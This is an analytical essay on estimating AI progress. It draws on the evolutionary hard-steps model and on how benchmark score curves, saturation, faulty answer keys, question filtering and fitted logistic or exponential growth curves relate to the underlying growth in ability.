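A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose average waiting time exceeds the period in which a planet can support life. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. The dates of hard steps are weak evidence of how hard each one was, but they can limit estimates of how many there were.

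The chance of completing one hard step grows roughly in proportion to the time available, so the chance of completing n of them in time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that complete all n within the window W, the share that finish by time t is (t/W)^n. On average, the last step therefore comes n/(n + 1) of the way through the window. The steps divide the window into n + 1 intervals of equal average length, including the time left over at the end. The difficulty of the steps cancels out, so successful planets follow the same average schedule whether the expected time for each step is ten times or a trillion times the length of the window.

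If there had been many hard steps, we would expect intelligence to have arrived shortly before Earth became uninhabitable. Hanson assumed Earth would stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years, which means intelligence arrived 80% of the way through a 5.5-billion-year window. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that produce intelligence within such a window would do so that early.

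| Number of hard steps | Average date of the last step (billion years) | Share of successful planets as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.67 | 64% |
| 5 | 4.58 | 33% |
| 7 | 4.81 | 21% |
| 20 | 5.24 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5.45 | 2 in 10 billion |

If the model is right, the date when intelligence evolved on Earth rules out a need for hundreds of extremely lucky steps, but it is fully consistent with a single step that succeeds on only one planet in 10^1000.

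Earth's date is also weak evidence for several hard steps rather than one, because five steps make that date only about twice as probable as one step does. Simpson (2016), in *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life*, compared the two versions using a standard method that penalises a model for each extra adjustable parameter, and found the single-step version slightly better.

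Estimates of the number of hard steps depend heavily on how long Earth will remain habitable. Carter originally assumed that it would support life until the sun ran out of hydrogen, about 5 billion years from now, which suggested one or two hard steps. After climate studies reduced the estimated time remaining to about a billion years, he raised the number to between four and eight. His preferred list of six is the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation. He warned against taking the exact number too seriously, because the random scatter in each date is about as large as the average gap between steps.

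### Life's early start

Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the first oceans, and many scientists take this as evidence that life starts easily. But if intelligence needs billions of years of further evolution, observers will evolve only on planets where life began early. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how much evidence for an easy start remains after accounting for this selection effect.

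In their model, life starts at a constant rate of λ per billion years. Let a be the time from when the planet became suitable to the earliest sign of life, and let b be the longest delay that would still have left time for us to evolve. Given that observers exist, the probability of a start as early as ours is

(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

This likelihood is close to 1 when life starts easily and close to a/b when it almost never starts, so the likelihood ratio between the two can't exceed b/a. In the optimistic case, a is 0.2 billion years and b is 3 billion, so the ratio is 15. In the conservative cases, a is 0.8 billion years and b is 0.9 billion, so the ratio is only 1.1.

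Even with a ratio of 15, the answer depends mainly on the starting beliefs. Spiegel and Turner tried three ways of expressing ignorance about the rate at which life starts, within a range of roughly 0.001 to 1,000 times per billion years. The table shows the probability under each that life starts less than once per billion years on average, using the optimistic dates.

| What we treat as equally probable | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
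|---|---|---|
| Every rate | 0.1% | about 0.01% |
| Every order of magnitude of the rate | 50% | 12% |
| Every average waiting time | 99.9% | over 99% |

*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) avoids much of this problem by reporting only the likelihood ratio between a fast start to life and a slow one. It also treats the evolution of intelligence as a second random process with an unknown rate. Using the oldest microfossils, Kipping found odds of about 3 to 1 for a fast start. The odds that intelligence rarely emerges were only 3 to 2.

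The case for a fast start has since become stronger. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses a genetic estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, about 200 million years after the first oceans. For dates this early, Kipping's formula for the minimum odds in favor of a fast start is the habitable period divided by twice the delay before life appeared. A period of 5.304 billion years and a delay of 0.204 billion give odds of 13 to 1, above the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. Someone who began with even odds would become 93% confident in a fast start, but someone who began at a million to one against it would still be at about 77,000 to one against. Kipping cautions that the genetic date may be wrong, and that planets with conditions like Earth's may be very rare.

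An early start is also weaker evidence that life began easily if there were many hard steps, because the first of them would then have to come early. Suppose the last hard step came after 4.4 billion years. If the origin of life was the only earlier hard step, it had a 4.5% chance of falling in the first 0.2 billion years. If it was the first of four earlier hard steps, the chance was 17%. A start this early would be almost certain if life began very easily, so the likelihood ratio in favour of an easy start is about 22 in the first case and about 6 in the second.

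Brewer and colleagues also conclude that life may arise at a low rate despite its early start on Earth, though AI developers don't need to create life. They find that our late arrival is only weak evidence that intelligence evolves slowly. They show that some earlier analyses seemed to disagree because they treated different facts as evidence. For example, one took the present age of the Earth as given, while another counted it as part of the data.

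### Delays that need no luck

Carter's argument assumes that nothing held evolution back, and he found it hard to think of anything that could have. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that Earth scientists can easily think of possible causes, the most familiar being a lack of oxygen. The atmosphere contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of Earth's history, and the level settled near today's only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's level. Open fires need about 88%. By their account, Earth has been suitable for people for only the last 9% of its history.

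Cells with nuclei and animals need much less oxygen than we do, but they too probably had to wait for the first major rise in oxygen, which was complete by about 2.2 billion years ago. Each step might have been almost inevitable once the environment allowed it. If humans could have evolved only from 400 million years ago onward, and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, then we appeared less than a third of the way through the available time, which isn't late enough to be a coincidence that needs explaining.

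Carter considered this objection in 2007. He argued that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise could have been a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues point to models in which oxygen eventually reaches modern levels once the right kind of photosynthesis has evolved. But they accept that nobody knows how typical Earth's development was. If the rise of oxygen needed great luck, the hard-steps model would still hold, with a geological step in place of a biological one.

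Evolutionary steps are usually judged to be hard because they seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues doubt that we can tell whether a step happened only once. Over a billion years ago, an ancestor of today's plants absorbed a bacterium that became its means of photosynthesis. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they discovered that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately acquired photosynthetic structures from another bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them. The first species to make a breakthrough may also prevent others from repeating it, as humans may have done.

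The most popular candidates for hard steps are fairly evenly spaced, about 0.84 billion years apart on average. This fits the hard-steps model, which predicts equal average gaps, but the agreement is less impressive because some researchers have used even spacing as a criterion for choosing the steps. A series of environmental changes could also have produced these dates.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and the timing of evolutionary steps on Earth fits both explanations. Telescopes could help distinguish the two by examining the atmospheres of other planets. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on old Earth-like planets, then neither the origin of life nor the rise of oxygen usually needs extraordinary luck. If they are rare even where there are signs of simpler life, that would suggest a hard step between such life and the rise of oxygen.

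Simpson offers another explanation, in which planets differ greatly in how long they stay habitable. Mars, for instance, probably had surface water for only a small part of the sun's lifetime. If intelligence always takes 4 billion years to evolve and few planets stay habitable that long, most observers will live on planets that stay habitable only a little longer. In Simpson's model, if the number of planets falls with the fifth power of their habitable period, the average period on planets with observers is 5.3 billion years, so observers would typically arrive late in that period even though evolution needed no luck.

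He suggests that growth in body size may have determined how long evolution took to produce humans. Getting from a microbe to a person required size to increase by about 16 orders of magnitude, or 53 doublings. At his estimate of 55 million years per doubling for the largest organisms, this would take 2.9 billion years. If body size or oxygen caused most of the delay, the Earth's age when humans appeared provides almost no evidence about how hard it is to design a mind.

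### The last six million years

The most recent part of the timetable is the most clearly relevant to AI. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has probably happened since then. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, the other six would be scattered at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6 / 4,400, or 0.8%. The conclusion also holds if Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps.

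This is modestly encouraging for anyone who hopes to build human-level AI. It suggests that getting from a system with all the general abilities of an ape to human intelligence would not require a long series of inventions that evolution had almost no chance of making.

The inference assumes, however, that hard steps are never undone. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall) extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that reverse earlier progress. If an asteroid can wipe out every species with some crucial innovation, intelligent life is more likely to evolve on planets where the next steps follow quickly. Hard steps could then come closer together than the simple model predicts. Shulman and Bostrom expect this effect to be limited at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a long gap between disasters also gives hard steps more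 time to happen.

Some kinds of luck don't affect when evolutionary steps occur. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve on a planet always crowds out its rivals, and only one type in a million can develop into a human-level brain. Human-level brains would then evolve on a millionth as many planets as if every type could develop into one, but on the same schedule. Shulman and Bostrom note that similar dead ends might occur in engineering, although engineers are better than evolution at abandoning a design and starting again.

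A single hard step since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees would also be enough to make human intelligence extraordinarily rare. Carter's original candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development, according to Prokopenko and colleagues. We cannot infer from the dates of evolutionary steps how hard such a breakthrough would be for evolution, let alone for engineers.

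Changes that were easy for evolution could still take engineers a lot of work. Suppose the human brain differs from an ape's by 1,000 useful changes, none of them a hard step. Natural selection can spread many such changes through a population at the same time. If engineers had to discover each one separately, and each took ten researcher-years, they would need 10,000 researcher-years. If they found a training method that produced all the changes together, they might need only a few researcher-years. Both possibilities are consistent with the 6 million years that evolution took.

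## Benchmark scores over time

AI benchmarks provide many more dated milestones than the record of evolution, which comes from a single planet, and these milestones come from AI systems themselves. Scores on a benchmark usually stay low while most of its questions are too hard for every model, climb quickly for a year or two, and then level off near the top, forming an S-curve over time.

Scores on a fixed set of questions can rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again while ability rises at a constant pace. The curve's shape alone therefore doesn't show that research had a slow start, a breakthrough and then diminishing returns.

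### How the mix of questions shapes the curve

Suppose that each question has a difficulty and each model has an ability on the same scale, and that a model answers correctly whenever its ability is at least as high as the question's difficulty. Let a(t) be the ability of the best model at time t, and let F(x) be the share of questions whose difficulty is x or lower. The best score at time t is then

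S(t) = F(a(t))

Now suppose ability rises by one unit a year, from 1 in year 1 to 5 in year 5, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3. The table shows the scores on two such tests, one with a narrow spread of difficulties (standard deviation 0.5) and one with a wide spread (standard deviation 2).

| Year | Score on the narrow test | Score on the wide test |
|---|---|---|
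| 1 | nearly 0% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 69% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 84% |

Between years 2 and 4, scores rise from 2% to 98% on the narrow test and from 31% to 69% on the wide one. A journalist might therefore report a revolution or steady progress in the same models, depending on which test they followed.

The slope of the curve is

S′(t) = F′(a(t)) × a′(t)

How fast a benchmark score rises depends on how many of the test's questions are near the models' current level and how fast ability is rising. In year 3, scores rise at a rate of 80 points a year on the narrow test and 20 on the wide one, entirely because the narrow test has four times as many of its questions near that level. Once few questions remain above the models' level, the score has to rise more slowly, even if ability is accelerating.

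As in item response theory, a real model's chance of success falls gradually as questions get harder, rather than at a sharp cut-off. Its expected score is the average of those chances over all the questions. This smooths the curve, but its shape still depends on which questions the designers included.

### Different histories with the same scores

We can prove that a score curve alone never determines how ability grew. Take any observed curve S that rises over time, and any path of ability a that also rises. Because a never returns to an earlier value, we can run it backwards: a⁻¹(x) is the date when ability reached x. Now choose the mix of questions

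F(x) = S(a⁻¹(x))

This F rises with x and stays between 0 and 100%, so it is a possible mix of questions. Substituting it into the formula for the score gives

F(a(t)) = S(a⁻¹(a(t))) = S(t)

The chosen path therefore reproduces the observed curve exactly. Since any rising path would work, we can't tell from the scores alone whether growth in ability was steady, accelerating or slowing.

The problem remains even when ability has real units, so this is not just another case of relabelling an ordinal scale. Suppose a test has tasks of different lengths, measured in hours of skilled human work, and a model completes every task up to a certain length. Both histories in this table fit the same scores.

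| Year | Score | Longest task completed, if it doubles each year | Longest task completed, if it grows by 3 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 2 | 16% | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 | 50% | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | 84% | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| 5 | 98% | 16 hours | 16 hours |

After another year, models would complete 32-hour tasks if growth continued exponentially and 19-hour tasks if it continued steadily. More scores from the same test would not help us tell which kind of growth has occurred, but timing people on the tasks would. We would expect 84% of the tasks to take people 8 hours or less if growth was exponential, and fewer than half if it was steady.

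Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve the problem either. If a second test produces the curve S₂, we can keep the same path of ability and choose F₂(x) = S₂(a⁻¹(x)), and we can do the same for any number of tests. The capability indices described earlier avoid this problem only by assuming that the curve relating ability to score has the same standard form for every benchmark.

Some mixes of easy and hard questions are less plausible than others. Steady growth in ability might require every benchmark to have nearly all its questions at one level of difficulty. If so, and if the designers had worked independently and aimed for variety, we should consider steady growth less likely. But the evidence against it would come from what we know about the designers and their questions.

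### Gaps between questions

A test's scores can also stall while models improve. Suppose half the questions have difficulties spread evenly between 1 and 2, the other half have difficulties between 4 and 5, and ability again rises by one unit a year. The score reaches 50% in year 2, stays there until year 4, and reaches 100% in year 5. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that AI made no progress between years 2 and 4.

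*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (October 2026) proves how large an improvement a gap in the difficulty of a benchmark's questions can hide. It places the questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and defines G as the width of the widest interval that contains none. It then considers a model that improves by at least some fixed amount throughout a range of width w. If w is no larger than G, the whole range might fall inside the gap, and a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect the improvement only 5% of the time, however often researchers repeated the questions. If w is larger than G, at least one question must lie within the range, so enough repetitions make detection almost certain.

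To find out how common large gaps are, the same study estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 popular benchmarks from seven fields, including mathematics, programming and medicine. It ran 12 models of very different sizes on most of the benchmarks, up to 32 times per question, and reused published results for those that test agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). Eight of the 25 had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. AMC23, which has 40 mathematics competition problems, had the widest, at 22%, and its five widest gaps together covered 54%. Small tests are bound to have gaps, but the larger HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, had one covering 17%. The widest gap in ZebraLogic, which has 1,000 logic puzzles, was under 3%.

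The theorem describes the worst case, and general improvements are unlikely to fall entirely inside a gap. They can't do so in the item response model that the study used to estimate difficulty, because a rise in ability increases the chance of success on every question. The theorem matters for improvements that this model leaves out, such as training that helps only with problems of intermediate difficulty. The widths of the gaps depend on the choice of scale, but no rescaling could put a question into a gap.

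The study's other measure is how far, on average, a benchmark's questions would have to move along the scale to be evenly spread. For ten of the 25 benchmarks, this distance was at least a tenth of the scale. A second theorem shows that the gap between two models on a benchmark can differ from their gap on an evenly spread test by at most L × W, where W is this average distance and L is the fastest rate at which the performance difference between the models changes along the scale. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, W is 0.164. With L = 1, a 10-point lead on MATH-500 could become a 6-point deficit on an evenly spread test, but a 20-point lead would remain a lead.

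Most users have some idea where models differ. An even spread of question difficulty is a reasonable default for those who don't, but a company that mostly asks easy questions should want a test with mostly easy questions.

A few new questions can reduce these gaps. The study used a language model to rewrite existing questions until their difficulty fell near the middle of a gap, and human experts then checked the rewritten questions. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by about a third on average, close to the most that three questions could achieve.

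### When the best models score alike

Under the item response formula, two systems whose abilities differ by one unit have success rates of 38% and 62% on a question whose difficulty is halfway between their abilities. On a question five units easier, their rates are 98.9% and 99.6%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models this effect and has questions separate systems best when their difficulty is close to the ability of the leading systems. As systems improve, fewer questions in a fixed test are hard enough to distinguish them well.

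They also assume that writing such questions will keep getting more expensive, because few experts can do it. That may be true, but it would raise the cost of measuring progress, not necessarily the cost of making it. A new exam for the best models could cost ten times as much as the last one even if the next gain in capability cost less than the previous gain.

Leaks also make a fixed test less informative. If questions or close variants enter the training data, models may recall the answers, so F shifts over time and scores can rise without any gain in the ability the test was meant to measure. Esposito and Zhang suggest that easy questions leak most, which would leave even more of the useful information in the hard ones.

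A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) distinguishes this from stagnation, in which the best models are also statistically indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling. If the five best models all score about 98%, they have probably saturated the test, but if they all score about 30%, the test has stagnated and a new training method might separate them again.

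Their index of saturation compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected in that gap. For scores s₁ and s₅ on a test with n questions, they calculate

noise = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ), where m = √n

R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88% on a 400-question test, m is 20, the noise is 9.9 points, R is 0.20 and the index is 0.96.

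The researchers applied this index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They began with 190 that appeared in 61 documents from major developers, kept those that were in regular use and had clear scoring rules and current leaderboards, and added others to cover a wider range of designs. They classed 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on the choice of m. The standard formula for sampling error uses n, but this would leave almost no noise in a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions, so the researchers set m to the square root of n. With 10,000 questions and the same scores of 90% and 88%, the standard formula gives an R of 4.5 and an index close to zero, while the researchers' formula gives an index of 0.82, which counts as high saturation. When they tried the standard formula, only 18%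 of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to 100%. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so scores on some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated below the real limit. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether scores have stagnated or reached that limit.

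In one study, older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the factors together. Part of the effect of the number of questions comes from the formula for the saturation index, because adding questions lowers the index even if no score changes. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

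Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, nor did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. The comparison of answer formats is reasonably informative because it used 28 benchmarks of one kind and 31 of the other. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to show that privacy doesn't help.

Once a test is saturated, its scores give only a lower limit on ability. If the longest task takes a person 16 hours, a model that can do 20-hour tasks and one that can do 200-hour tasks would both score near 100%.

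### Lucky guesses and wrong answer keys

Some tests level off below 100% because a perfect answer doesn't always earn a mark. Others start above zero because models can guess. If c is the score from guessing alone and u is the score of a model that knows every true answer, then

S(t) = c + (u − c) × F(a(t))

On a test with five options per question and an answer key that is wrong on one question in ten, random guessing scores about 20% (c) and solving every question correctly scores about 90% (u). Going from solving none of the questions to solving all of them therefore raises the score by 70 points instead of 100.

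Humanity's Last Exam was published in early 2025 with 2,500 questions. About 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing could earn up to about 5% of the marks. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported scores of 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They warned that small changes close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

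The exam's ceiling is harder to determine because experts dispute some of the official answers. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later had experts audit samples of 200 questions, and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set. After the research organisation FutureHouse argued that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong, Phan and colleagues reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which even one reviewer objected.

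Physics seems to be similar. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 multi-step reasoning questions in physics from the exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

Disagreement does not always mean the key is wrong. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question and the others did not. A model that always gave the true answer would score about 85% if the key were wrong in every disputed case, and 100% if it were never wrong.

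Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools. This is between 74% and 88% of the score a model would get by always giving the true answer, depending on where that ceiling lies. If scores level off at around 85% in the next year or two, faulty questions will be a plausible explanation. Researchers could check by having experts re-examine the questions on which every strong model is marked wrong, especially those where the models give the same answer.

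Faulty scoring has already affected other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Many benchmark designers now try their questions on existing models and discard the ones the models can answer. This keeps a test useful for longer, but it also lowers the scores of the models used as a filter.

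Suppose a model always gets 500 of a test's 1,000 questions right, never gets 300 right, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. Its expected score is 60%. The test's designer runs the model once and removes every question it answers correctly. That leaves about 400 questions, including the 300 it never gets right and about 100 that it missed by chance. On the shortened test, the model would get about 50 right and score about 12.5%, although it hasn't changed.

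A different model that also scores 60% on the full set, but makes unrelated mistakes, would still score about 60% on the shortened test. It would seem nearly 50 points better than the first model, even though the two are equally able. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the false gain should usually be smaller, but it benefits every model that the designers did not use as a filter, including all later ones.

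Humanity's Last Exam required contributors to test each question on a panel of AI models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. They could submit a question with a short exact answer only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and human reviewers then reduced these to 2,500. The filter therefore rejected over 80% of attempts, but the share of distinct questions it rejected is uncertain because contributors could revise a question and try again.

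Phan and colleagues say the low scores were "partially by design". The panel models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, above zero partly because they sometimes correctly answer a question they failed before. If the organisers had kept the rejected questions, o1 would have started well above 8.0%, and the same later improvement in ability would have added fewer points.

The best score on the full exam has risen from o1's 8.0% to 74.2% in less than two years. Some of this rise comes from the filter, and some from a change in conditions, since Fable 5.2 used tools while the original evaluation only prompted models for answers. The improvement is still real, because the panel models failed nearly all of these questions during filtering and a later system answered about three-quarters of them.

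The filter is also why the curve starts near zero when the exam came out. Designers tend to write a new benchmark when the old ones are saturated, and they make its questions slightly too hard for current models. How long scores then take to rise depends partly on how far the hardest questions are beyond those models' abilities.

Google researchers used a much weaker filter for a test of questions that are easy for people. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), they started with elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of similar kinds. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each original question had to be easy to explain and solve, and a failure on it had to seem absurd for an advanced model. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in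 four tries. The finished test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

Even if all five models had a 97% chance of success on each try, a question would pass the filter 46% of the time, because twenty tries give many chances to fail. So it is unsurprising that the best five of the 18 models tested scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, while the first models to take Humanity's Last Exam scored below 10%. These starting scores reflect both how strictly the designers filtered their questions and what the models could do.

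Scores also depend on the scoring rule. When Kelly and colleagues counted a success on any of several tries, the same five models reached 100%. When they required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Some of that drop comes from requiring repeated success, since a model with an independent 97% chance on each try would succeed four times in a row only 89% of the time. The inconsistency is still a limitation for anyone who wants to use a model unsupervised, and a chart of single-try scores would not show it.

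This test also exposes a weakness in the formula S = F(a), which assumes that models solve questions in order of difficulty. Advanced models can solve problems that almost no one can, yet they still miscount mugs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with it than with text. A single ability score therefore averages over skills that may be improving at very different rates. The test was designed to find absurd failures, so it shows that they exist but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

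### What a score curve can establish

If a system correctly answers a benchmark question it could not have memorised, that is good evidence that AI could answer that question by that date, regardless of what else was on the test or how its questions were chosen. Humanity's Last Exam kept some questions private to check for memorisation. A system that did much better on the published questions than on comparable private ones would probably have seen some of the published ones in training. Records of which questions each system solved are more useful than percentages for showing what AI could do by a given date, because two systems with the same score may have solved different questions.

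Scores can also put bounds on a model's ability if someone measures how hard the questions are without using models' answers. Suppose researchers time skilled people on every task in a test and find the following.

| Human time | Share of tasks that take no longer |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40% |
| 2 hours | 55% |
| 4 hours | 70% |
| 8 hours | 85% |
| 16 hours | 95% |

The best model scores 45% one year and 75% the next. If guessing adds at most 5 points to a score and wrong answer keys remove at most 10, the best model actually solves between 40% and 55% of the tasks in the first year and between 70% and 85% in the second. If models also solve shorter tasks before longer ones, the length of the longest task they can solve rises from between 1 and 2 hours to between 4 and 8 hours, which is between one and three doublings in a year.

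These limits depend on the assumption that models solve shorter tasks first, which is only roughly true. Researchers can test this assumption by checking how often models fail short tasks and complete long ones. They can also narrow the range by correcting the answer keys and including more tasks between 1 and 8 hours long. Difficulties estimated from the models' own answers would not serve the same purpose, because they don't show how much human work a task represents.

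Even an exact figure for the growth in ability would not show how much research or computing power it took.

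## Forecasts from fitted growth curves

Forecasters often fit a curve to past measurements of ability and extend it into the future. They usually rely on METR's time horizons, which express ability in hours of skilled human work. If horizons grow exponentially, they double at a fixed interval, and within a few years models will complete tasks that take people months. If they follow a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, they grow almost exponentially at first and then level off at a ceiling.

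### Why early data hide the ceiling

A logistic curve for the horizon h at time t is

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. The inflection point t₀ is the date when h reaches half of K and its yearly gains begin to shrink. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so we can ignore the 1:

h ≈ K × e^(−r·t₀) × e^(rt)

This is an exponential with growth rate r and starting value K × e^(−r·t₀). Early data can determine both, but not K and t₀ separately, because a high ceiling with a late inflection can give the same starting value as a low ceiling with an early one. The table compares two curves with r = 1.

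| Time | Ceiling 100, inflection at 5 | Ceiling 10,000, inflection at 9.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4.74 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 8 | 95 | 1,680 |

Up to time 2, the curves differ by about 5% or less, although one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other.

A logistic curve grows at a proportional rate of r × (1 − h/K), where K is the ceiling. When h is 1% of the ceiling, this rate is only 1% lower than that of an exponential curve. The ceiling affects the data only through this slowdown, which measurement errors easily hide. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. Errors in comparisons between models are only a bit smaller.

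### When better measurements would help

If we know that the curve is logistic, this problem is practical, and unlimited data would solve it. Exact values at three equally spaced dates are enough to find the ceiling, however early they are. Writing x for 1/h at each date,

1/K = (x₀x₂ − x₁²) / (x₀ + x₂ − 2x₁)

The formula gives a ceiling of K = 100 for the exact values of the lower curve at times 0, 1 and 2. If the last reading is 5% too low, the calculated ceiling falls to 27. If the last reading is 5% too high, growth seems to be speeding up and the formula gives a negative number, so there appears to be no ceiling.

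If we don't know the form of the curve, even perfect measurements can't reveal the ceiling. Horizons could follow an exponential until today and then level off next month, next decade or never. The measurements so far would be the same in each case, so we couldn't distinguish between these possibilities until the levelling off began.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four forms of growth curve to METR's data up to GPT-5.2. The four forms predicted held-out results about equally well but gave very different dates for two future milestones. The table shows the average forecasts.

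| Form of growth | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The same analysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimated date barely differed from the prior belief, so the data provided almost no evidence about when that date would be.

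### The dispute over METR's trend

Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to horizons by fitting a straight line to their logarithms. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The line explained 98% of the variation in the logarithms, and an exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

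Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disagreed. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 models that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They minimised the squared errors in the horizons themselves and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

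They also proposed a model with two components, base ability and reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the first, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. The formula is

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without this training. In the main version, each component follows its own logistic curve. Because the components multiply, improvements in reasoning can sustain growth when base ability levels off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several such curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. From their fit, they estimated the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. If their model is right, growth will soon stop unless there is another breakthrough. They left it to others to judge how likely such a breakthrough is.

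They fitted the two-part model to success and failure on individual tasks and also tried exponential and flexible (spline) curves for its components. The table gives the mean squared error of each fit.

| Curve | What the fit was designed to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons | 27 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Two-part logistic | Task results | 204 |
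| Two-part spline | Task results | 512 |
| Two-part exponential | Task results | 2,875 |

When horizons are measured in minutes, the single logistic curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair. It measures errors in minutes, which the logistic curve was designed to minimise. Squared error in minutes also depends mostly on the newest models, whereas an error of a factor of two on a logarithmic scale counts equally for every model. For example, predicting twice GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon adds only 29 to the total squared error, while a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds 299.

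The single logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. The researchers tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

Their own results show how much the fitting method matters. If γ₂ is small enough, the two-part exponential matches a single exponential almost exactly. Its error would therefore be about as small or smaller if both fits had minimised the same error, but it is more than eight times as large. The three two-part curves are easier to compare with one another because they share a fitting method. Even for those, a better test would be how well each curve predicts task results that the researchers left out of the fit.

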